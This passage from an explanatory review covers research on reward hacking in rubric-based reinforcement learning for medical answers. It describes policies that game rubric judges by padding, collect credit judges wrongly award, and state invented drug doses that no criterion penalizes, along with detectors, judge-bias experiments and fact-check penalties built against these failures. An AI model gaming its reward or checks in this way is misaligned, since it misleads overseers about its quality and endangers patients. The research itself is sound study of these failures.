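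They couldn't just pool all these responses. Hard questions tend to produce low rubric scores and many errors, so a pooled analysis makes it look as if satisfying the rubric goes with fewer errors. They therefore compared each prompt only with itself. For prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, they subtracted the prompt's average over all checkpoints from each measure:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

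The remaining variation reflects changes in the answers to one question as training proceeds. The correlations with the share of criteria met were as follows (those for length come from all 500 prompts):

| Criteria met | Response length | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0.525 | 0.439 | 0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence-based | −0.005 | 0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |

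Responses that met more presence-based criteria were usually longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were incorrect stayed about the same however many of these criteria a response met, so the policy earned points mainly by making more claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer that grows from ten claims to thirty goes from one error to three. The number of errors matters more to a patient than the rate, because any one of them could lead to a wrong dose.

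This favors the second explanation, more claims rather than less checking, but the evidence is modest. A correlation of 0.204 means presence-based satisfaction accounts for about 4% of the variation in incorrect claims for a given prompt. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that the error rate stayed constant during training. The team repeated the analysis on HealthBench and described the error rate as generally non-decreasing over the run.

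In the absence-based row, by contrast, responses that met more criteria had slightly fewer errors and a lower error rate, and they were no longer than other responses. These correlations are also weak, but they are what one would expect if absence-based criteria detect some of the faults that presence-based criteria miss.

### The trained model under physicians' rubrics

Since machines wrote the training rubrics, the omissions might be a weakness of machine-written lists. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore evaluated the same checkpoints on HealthBench, using the physician-written criteria. They did no further training, so this tests whether physicians' rubrics detect the decline but can't show what training on those rubrics would do.

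By HealthBench's own formula, the policy improved from 0.212 to 0.308. A developer who reported only that score would announce a gain of 45%. The rubric-free judges again disagreed, though less strongly:

| | RubricHub prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model wins with the rubric (majority vote) | 86.3% | 67.8% |
| Base model wins without it (majority vote) | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| Change in completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
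| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Change in relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Change in safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Change in overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Length, as a multiple of the base model's | 2.8 | 1.7 |

HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on absence-based criteria, against 8.6% in RubricHub, partly because it has negative points. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects on HealthBench as consistent with this more balanced set. But that balance can't explain why overall quality fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, because the policy had never trained on HealthBench rubrics and the judges who rated overall quality never saw them. The difference must come from the conversations and from the policy's answers, which lengthened much less.

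Verdicts based on the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench carried some information about overall quality, whereas those based on RubricHub's rubrics carried almost none. When HealthBench's criteria favored the base model, the rubric-free judges agreed 74% of the time. When the criteria favored the trained model, those judges chose the base model 49% of the time. Negative points may partly explain why the physicians' rubrics did better, but physicians also chose different content to reward, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

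Negative points would probably matter more during training. On HealthBench, the policy's gains on presence-based criteria were worth about 6.6 points of the total, counting avoided penalties as earned. Failing every absence-based criterion that the base model met would have lowered the score by 16 points. With these weights, unlike RubricHub's, gains of that size from added content couldn't offset failing all of those criteria.

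In this run, satisfaction of HealthBench's absence-based criteria barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%, while rubric-free factual correctness fell by 0.42. Satisfaction of criteria against specific unwanted content fell by 4.5 points, but a 4.7-point rise in the correctness category offset it. The physicians' rubrics reflected some of the damage, but the overall rubric score still rose.

### How much weight the rubric-free verdict can bear

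The claim that the policy got worse depends on the rubric-free judgments, which have their own criteria. The judges' prompt defines scoring scales for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Padding counts against a response on both the conciseness and relevance scales. The judges are also instructed that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate".

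The factual scale also penalizes length. A response scores 5 for one or two incorrect claims and 3 for three or four, regardless of how many correct claims it makes, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate. Taken literally, the drop of 0.85 corresponds to about one more error per answer.

The average change in completeness, factual correctness and safety is +0.02, so the trained model did no worse on these three qualities together. Its lower overall rating comes from padding, which hurt its scores for conciseness and relevance, and from any extra weight the judges gave to accuracy over completeness. That weighting is reasonable in medicine, but someone who values thoroughness and doesn't mind reading 900 words could prefer the trained model on the same ratings.

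No physician took part in this comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues did test the panel against medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, and its members reached a macro F1 of roughly 0.80. In that test, the experts judged whether responses from other models met individual criteria. The result supports the panel's ability to apply a rubric but doesn't show that physicians would share its overall preferences.

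Each configuration also had only one training run, so another random seed might have given a larger or smaller reversal. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is observational. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria, response length and errors rose together during training, but the team did not vary the balance of the criteria to test whether that affected the outcome. They acknowledge both limits and suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties as the next experiment.

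### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published by another group in September 2026, reports a test with more runs and different judges. It trains two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics with three seeds each, then scores them on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and on its consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations.

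On the conversation-specific criteria, the smaller model improved from 26.6 to 32.1. On the consensus criteria, it fell from 54.1 to an average of 26.0, and no seed scored above 28.4. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, so the wording of a rubric-free prompt can't be the only cause of this decline. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still applied the criteria, but it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65.

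The group also ran blind comparisons of 300 pairs of medical answers, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 136 pairs and the trained one in 71, with no consistent preference in the rest. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model in 229 pairs and the trained one in 16. DeepSeek's preference varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the exact percentages from Mahmoud and colleagues' single run deserve little trust.

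The choice of judge mattered even more in science. DeepSeek preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model by 151 to 15. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently. On writing tasks, both judges overwhelmingly chose the trained model. The evidence for a reversal is therefore strongest in medicine.

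*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the weighted sum causes the problem, and disputes the diagnosis that the rubrics leave out important faults. A response that misses the one decision that matters, such as sending a patient to hospital, can make up the lost points with easier material. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but put the criteria in groups, each of which earned points only if all its criteria were met. The score on the consensus criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. When the judge instead read the whole list and gave one mark, the score was 36.7.

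Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter, but this didn't help much, and the score was still only 27.1. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the low score, although the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's.

The experiments show that aggregation matters, but the abstract's claim that the medical criteria are not to blame is too strong. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Another variant kept the ordinary weighted sum and added to every rubric one criterion requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. That raised the score to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't count this criterion as part of its method, because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used for the evaluation. But because of that resemblance,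 the result shows that the original rubrics lacked something physicians look for, and that supplying it helped.

The researchers' most direct evidence of an omission in the rubric comes from a test they ran before any training. They took the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and inserted a recommendation for a risky test that the patient didn't need. Under the weighted sum, this changed the reward by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1. Naming an additional rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. When the researchers grouped the criteria differently without rewriting them, the needless test lowered the reward by 1.4 points. It lowered the reward by 5.8 points after a language model rewrote each group to include a condition that would make the whole group fail.

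## Better judges and the errors they still cannot see

With a strong judge, the answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy mostly met the criteria they earned points for, but the rubric-free judges still preferred the base model's answers. A weak judge adds another problem, because it gives points for criteria that the answers don't meet. Researchers can measure these undeserved points closely and have found ways to reduce them. But their methods take the rubric as given, which limits what they can do about errors the rubric doesn't list, such as an invented paracetamol dose.

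### Counting the credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 training steps, they compared the judge's verdicts on 300 test questions per subject with those of the reference panel. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

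A new credit at checkpoint $t$ is a criterion that the training judge marks as met at $t$ but did not mark as met at the previous checkpoint. Counting only new credits isolates what the policy is currently learning.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

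By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly won rubric weight was for criteria that the panel unanimously considered unmet. The same problem occurred in larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates can be high even when a judge disagrees with the panel on few verdicts, because most criteria go unmet. In a test on the base model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited only about 5% of all medical criteria. If an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria and the judge credits those plus five others, one in six of its credits is wrong.

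A better judge improved the policy on an outside measure, a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

Some of the errors that remain under the strong training judge (the 15–21%) may be the panel's mistakes rather than the judge's. In the test against medical experts, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached a macro F1 of 0.80, about the same as the panel's members, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes panel mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

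Suppose the policy writes Response A to the painkiller question at one checkpoint and Response B, with the threefold overdose, at the next. The judge newly credits the criterion on warning symptoms, and the panel agrees. The exploitation rate is zero because it counts only criteria, and no criterion covers the dose.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 new credits. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The painkiller rubric can illustrate them:

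- **Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge credits "advises against ibuprofen and similar drugs at this stage" when the answer mentions only ibuprofen.
- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The answer tells the woman to ask her doctor before taking any painkiller, and the judge credits the same criterion, although the answer never advises against ibuprofen.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge credits "explains which symptoms should send her to a doctor" for a general paragraph about back pain in pregnancy.

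The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. In every case, the judge wrongly gives points for a criterion that is in the rubric, so even a perfect judge would still give Response B full marks.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of three expensive models throughout training is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. It measures how similar the policy's ordinary answers are to those it writes when given the rubric.

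They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, and the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. The policy therefore scores each answer twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

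Here $n$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $o_{i,j}$ is one answer. The two $\ell$ terms are that answer's average log-probability per token without and with the rubric. If these are −1.2 and −0.9, the answer contributes −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when grading with the rubric and 0.25 when grading without it, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

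The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four runs. Two curves that both rise through most of a run often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. Under the weak judges, the training reward kept rising until at or near the end of the run, long after the panel's reward had peaked. A trainer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop.

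But the panel's reward is a rubric score, so a diagnostic that tracks that reward misses whatever the rubric omits. With the painkiller rubric in its instructions, the policy would cover ibuprofen, paracetamol and the warning symptoms. If it tends to invent a maximum dose, it can do so with or without the rubric, and the gap may still close. The instructions tell the policy to stay truthful where a criterion would require a falsehood, but no criterion here requires one.

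In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing through the final checkpoint, so a trainer relying on it would have continued. But that checkpoint lost to the base model in the rubric-free comparison.

### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout*, published by another group led from Scale AI in August 2026, changes the reward instead of the judge. If every criterion counts at every step, a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy "well-organized" can earn those points on thousands of questions. The proposed method leaves out a random share of the criteria, such as 30% or 50%, each time the policy trains on a question, but always keeps at least three. The judge scores all 16 responses to a question on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison within the group fair, and the selection changes at the next step.

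The researchers train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much and is used only for evaluation. Every 20 steps, both judges grade answers to new questions with different rubrics, taken from the hard portion of HealthBench for medicine and from ResearchQA for science. The researchers track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge credits (*overclaim*), and the reward on the training questions under the full rubric.

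Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
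| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Reward on training questions | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout mainly slowed the later decline in the medical score. It barely changed the best score of the run, which was 31.2% without it and 31.5% with it. A variant, Block Dropout, groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same shortcut. For the largest policy, it raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

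The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Almost every setting had a single run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical policy had two with 50% dropout. One averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The main results use the first run, which shows a gain of 3 points, and the comparison with Block Dropout uses the second, which shows none. Block Dropout leads that comparison by 25.9% to 23.1%, but it trailed by 25.1% to 26.2% in the earlier pair of runs. The science result is more convincing, since the 8-billion-parameter policy gained 6.4 points with 30% dropout and 7.0 with 50%.

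These evaluations go beyond the training rubrics. If the training rubric omits something that HealthBench's physicians included in theirs, the stronger judge can detect the resulting loss. It can't detect a fault that neither rubric covers, and *Rubric Dropout* includes no rubric-free comparison.

### Whether dropping criteria helps with an omission

On the painkiller rubric, the method would do nothing, because it always keeps three criteria and the rubric has only three. If it could drop one, dropping the criterion on warning symptoms would make Responses A and B tie, and dropping either of the other two would make B win. No selection of criteria lets A beat B, so dropout can slow the reinforcement of the false dose but can't reverse it. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects more generally that remedies applied during training don't fix the rubric's defects.

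Dropout could also create an omission where the full rubric has none. If the example had a fourth criterion, "states no incorrect dose", with a weight of 4, A would score 12 out of 14 and B would score 10 under the full rubric, giving A an advantage of +1 in a group of two. If each step drops one of the four criteria at random, A scores higher whenever the dose criterion remains. In the quarter of steps without it, B scores higher and training reinforces the overdose. A's average advantage therefore falls from +1 to +0.5.

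The mathematical argument for dropout implies the same weakness. Let $u_i$ be a response's weighted lead over its group before division by the standard deviation, and $f$ the share of criteria dropped. If the method drops each criterion independently, the average lead shrinks by a factor of $1-f$, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(u_i) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is how far the verdict on criterion $k$ for response $i$ lies from the group's average verdict. The noise is greatest when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as a possible reason why the method discourages shortcuts that exploit a single criterion. But a lone criterion against false statements gives the same kind of lead, and in rubrics with little absence-based weight it may be the only protection. Block Dropout could remove more of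 that protection. If a rubric has two similarly worded accuracy criteria and the method drops half of all criteria, independent dropout removes both about a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a block does so about half the time.

One run is consistent with the worry about coverage. When the method dropped 60% of the criteria, the medical score fell to 27.7%, half a point below the run without dropout. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality, but a difference that small could easily be noise. They mention, but did not test, exempting certain criteria from dropout, which any rubric with safety or accuracy criteria would need.

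Of the failures a rubric leaves out, padding is the one dropout is most likely to reduce. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. With dropout, the policy's output stayed more varied. Such templates earn points from generic criteria about structure, so dropping those criteria at some steps makes the templates a less reliable way to earn points. If a false dose earns no points from any criterion, dropout has no similar reward to interrupt.

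### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins or which weakness of the judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which both are much easier to establish. One judge gives the usual rubric score, and a second adds a bonus whenever the response has a chosen feature:

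$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

The bonus indicator $b$ is 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features are certain words, a warm closing tone, a particular format, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature in turn, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

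They date the start of hacking to the step where the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature among top-scoring responses both pass a threshold. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common answer. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478, and it tended to come earlier when the feature already occurred in good answers. They measured that association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones:

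| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

A false dose that the rubric doesn't penalize also depends on appearing alongside content that earns points. The comparison with the planted features is loose, though, because those features earned a bonus and there were only six runs.

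CHERRL can't detect the false dose directly, because its "unbiased" judge uses the same rubric. If Response A contained self-praise in a run that rewards it, its score would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 and it would beat Response B. The gap between the judges would reveal the self-praise. But both judges give Response B 1.0, so its overdose adds nothing to the gap. Two of the researchers checked the unbiased scores by hand and found an average error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they also graded with the rubric.

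Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on Arena-Hard, which compares pairs of answers to general prompts, and on WritingBench, which tests writing. Training on HealthBench with no planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged, and lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1. That drop may have occurred because the policy forgot an unrelated skill. Neither Arena-Hard nor WritingBench measures whether the policy's medical answers had become less accurate.

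Their detection agent comes closer to finding unlisted faults because it reads the answers. The agent is a language model with analysis tools, and it receives the questions, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. The better version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference steps by 20 steps on average. A general coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 33 steps, and a monitor that examined each sampled step in isolation gave no alert in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

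In two HealthBench runs with other planted biases, versions of the agent also named growing length or verbosity as the problem, so the agent might notice padding that no criterion penalizes. An invented dose is harder to notice, because comparing early and late answers could show that they had begun to include maximum doses, but not that the figures were wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest successes involved features with visible traces in the text, and that subtler faults may need stronger outside evaluation or human review.

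## Checking every claim, including those no criterion mentions

Only outside evidence can show that a dose is wrong. Some training systems therefore add a fact check to the rubric. This check covers every statement in an answer, including those no criterion mentions, so it could catch the overdose in Response B.

### From an answer to a penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a 235-billion-parameter medical model, explains why its developers wanted such a check. They had trained the previous model, Baichuan-M2, mainly with rubric rewards. Once that model met the common criteria, it went after the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which made false statements more likely. For Baichuan-M3, a fact verifier works alongside the rubric judge:

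1. A small language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, which are single facts that make sense without the surrounding text. One claim from Response B might be "the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is 12 grams".
2. A second model searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources until it decides that it has enough evidence.
3. The same model labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
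4. The training system turns the labels into a penalty and combines it with the rubric reward.

The simplest penalty is proportional to the share of claims that fail. *Baichuan-M3* describes two ways for a policy to exploit it. The policy can pad its answer with true but trivial statements, which lowers the share without removing any error, or it can write short answers that risk little. The penalty that the developers chose is meant to prevent the padding:

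$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\,\frac{\sum_k w_k\, b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $b_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The system first groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true statement in different words doesn't reduce the penalty. The weight $w_k$ is the claim's similarity to the sentence it most resembles in the answer, and is meant to penalize errors in central statements more than errors in marginal ones. But adding different true statements can still reduce the penalty for a false one. With equal weights, the penalty for one false claim is 0.2 in an answer with five claims and 0.05 in an answer with twenty.

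To keep the penalty from making the policy too cautious, the system applies it mainly to answers that already do well on the rubric:

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(R_{\text{rubric}}-0.85)}}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.01 at a rubric score of 0.75 and above 0.99 at 0.95.

In the painkiller example, Response B has a rubric score of 1.0, so nearly the full penalty applies. If B makes four equally weighted claims, the false dose lowers its reward to 0.75, below Response A's 0.8. If it makes ten, its reward is 0.9, still above A's. Response C, which covers the same points without the false dose, gets 1.0 in both cases. With the penalty, a complete and accurate answer therefore always scores higher than B, but an accurate answer that leaves something out may not.

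Weak answers are barely penalized for errors. On a hard question where no response scores above 0.75, a response that states a false dose receives less than 1% of the full penalty.

### Half the false claims, at a small cost in rubric score

The developers compared the finished model with a version trained without the factuality signal. For this test, GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the verifier ran new searches instead of reusing stored results.

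| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality signal | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the factuality signal | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The report's overall hallucination rate counts each uncertain claim as half a refuted one. The signal lowered this rate from 6.5% to 3.5%, but it also lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. A developer choosing between the two versions of Baichuan-M3 by rubric score would pick the one with nearly twice the share of refuted claims.

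In a separate set of training runs, the rubric reward alone produced a HealthBench score of about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8% during training. Adding a fixed penalty stopped this increase but greatly lowered the HealthBench score. Varying the penalty with the rubric score reduced the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the HealthBench score at about 0.665.

In these runs the *share* of false claims rose, so penalizing that share could reduce errors. The penalty would have done little in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where errors grew mainly with the number of claims. A long answer can also contain several errors even when the share is low. The responses that Baichuan's team used to test claim extraction yielded about 47 claims on average. For answers of that length, the signal would reduce refuted claims from about 2.2 per answer to 1.2.

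The evaluation uses much the same procedure as the training signal, so a systematic mistake in how the verifier reads its sources could inflate the model's scores. The training signal is also unlikely to teach the model a correct dose it never learned. When the developers tested the model's existing knowledge, they found that training had mainly reduced false claims that contradicted that knowledge. They describe the remaining errors as mostly "honest", meaning that the model had learned something false, but by their own figures only 44.9% of the remaining false claims fully matched the model's knowledge.

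### MetaRubric's limit on what an unsupported answer can earn

To address judge error, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, make evidence part of the rubric score, without using a search. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria with an ordinary judge, and the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. One reason was *vacuous credit*, their term for points a judge awards for content the response doesn't contain. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

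In their method, the judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response fulfills it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. These scores still concern listed criteria, so the judge also rates the whole response in two ways. The support rating $U$ covers all its claims, and the quality rating $Q$ is the lowest of its marks for relevance, coherence and concision. If $S$ is the weighted score on the criteria, the rubric reward is

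$$R = \min(S,\,U)\times\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Under the instructions, the judge lowers $U$ for unsupported claims outside the rubric. Response B has an $S$ of 1.0. Suppose the judge notices the overdose and sets $U$ to 0.6. If A and B have the same $Q$ and A's claims are well supported, A now wins, with 0.8 to B's 0.6 before the quality factor. If the judge instead thinks the rest of B makes up for one bad sentence and sets $U$ to 0.9, B still wins. Padding lowers $Q$, but a $Q$ of zero only halves the reward.

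Like Baichuan's penalty, this limit mostly affects strong answers. If a response has a rubric score of 0.5, unsupported claims don't lower its reward until $U$ falls below 0.5.

The check also depends on the judge's knowledge. In MetaRubric, GPT-5.4-mini rates the criteria, support and quality in a single call, without splitting the response into claims or looking anything up. It uses any source material supplied with the task and, where the task allows, its own medical knowledge. It would probably flag a threefold overdose of paracetamol, though it might accept a wrong but plausible dose for a rare drug.

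A smaller part of the total reward comes from a reading test, in which a small language model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's response. The test measures whether the response contains the required facts, but adding a false claim usually doesn't change the score.

### How MetaRubric adjusts criteria to the policy's errors

After each stage of training, the system adds weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average and takes weight from the others. No weight can rise by more than 20%, and an optional criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

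Second, the system can reword an unclear criterion. Fan and Yoon's example is "considers the patient's location", which a response could satisfy by saying that guidelines differ between regions. The clearer version is "asks for the patient's location". A new wording must bring verdicts closer to a reference panel's on 20 cases set aside, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. During the HealthBench run with Qwen3-4B, the system revised 45.2% of the criteria.

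The review prevents the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does, but it also rules out new requirements. If the policy began to invent doses, MetaRubric couldn't add a criterion about them. Its main protections against failures the rubric omits are the judge's two ratings of the whole response.

The revised criteria helped little on their own. When Qwen3-4B was retrained with the final rubric held fixed, it scored 9.04 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard conversations, compared with 13.02 for the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric changes help because they match the policy's errors at each stage.

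The table gives scores on the same accuracy criteria, assigned by GPT-5.5, a stronger judge than the one used in training. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the GRPO algorithm.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric did better than GRPO with all three models. It also led GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA. The questions in PubMedQA are about medical abstracts and have known answers (yes, no or maybe), so these gains don't depend on a judge. But Dr. GRPO came close to MetaRubric on the accuracy criteria and beat it with Qwen3-4B. Each setting was run only once, so differences of less than a point between these two methods mean little.

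Without the evidence checks, Qwen3-4B lost 1.22 points, about half of its lead over GRPO. That test removed both the three-part scores and the limit set by $U$, so it can't show how much the limit contributed. The main results are good evidence that the policy met more of the physicians' accuracy criteria, but they include no count of unsupported claims, so they can't show whether it invented fewer facts that those criteria don't cover.

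### Well-written reports with little evidence behind them

A rubric and a fact check can rank the same systems very differently. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses both to evaluate finished systems that write expert reports, not to train them. The benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 fields. Experts wrote 101 rubric items that apply to every report and cover its analysis, structure, style, ethics and how well it fulfills the request. GPT-5.2 scores each item from 1 to 10, using a specialist's notes on what a report about that topic must contain.

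The notes helped the judges more than the items did. Across five judge models, the average correlation with experts' overall ratings was 0.63 with no criteria, 0.64 with the detailed items, and 0.73 with both the items and the notes.

The judge that applies the items doesn't open any sources. That is the job of a separate module, which uses GPT-5-mini to extract claims from the whole report, retrieve the web pages it cites and decide whether they support the claims. The results go into a score for "information integrity". The table compares it with the average of the five scores based on rubric items:

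| System | Rubric items | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning only | 6.99 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 6.91 | 5.57 |
| OpenAI's deep research system | 6.33 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning only | 6.45 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-235B, deep research | 5.66 | 6.44 |

GPT-5.2 without web search ranked first among the benchmark's 16 systems on the rubric items but twelfth on information integrity. Giving it web search more than doubled its integrity score and left its rubric average almost unchanged, so the rubric scores barely reflected whether a report had evidence behind it.

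An accurate report written from memory would get a low integrity score, because the score depends on the cited pages and on the reliability and variety of the sources. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a report is false.

Many citation checkers examine only sentences that have a citation. In the reports that Han and colleagues analyzed, 37.5% of the checkable claims had no citation of their own and relied on a source cited elsewhere in the report. Their module traces these claims to the earlier source, which raises the share of checkable claims it can verify from 62.5% to about 91%.

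The module doesn't check claims that have no source anywhere in the report. Han and colleagues give the example of a claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The made-up paracetamol dose would also go unchecked. Such claims lower a separate score for how much of the report has evidence, but unlike Baichuan's verifier, the module doesn't search for evidence elsewhere.

### Wrong verdicts and claims without a source

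Errors occur at every step of a fact check. The model that extracts claims during Baichuan's training found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same text, and a false claim that it misses doesn't lower the policy's reward. In *DEER*, the final version of the verifier was right on 77.0% of 100 claims that experts had labeled, but only five of those claims were unsupported, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the verifier finds false ones. Its accuracy was 88.5% on a set that included true claims altered by a negation or a changed number. The module also fails when sources are behind a paywall, because it can't read them.

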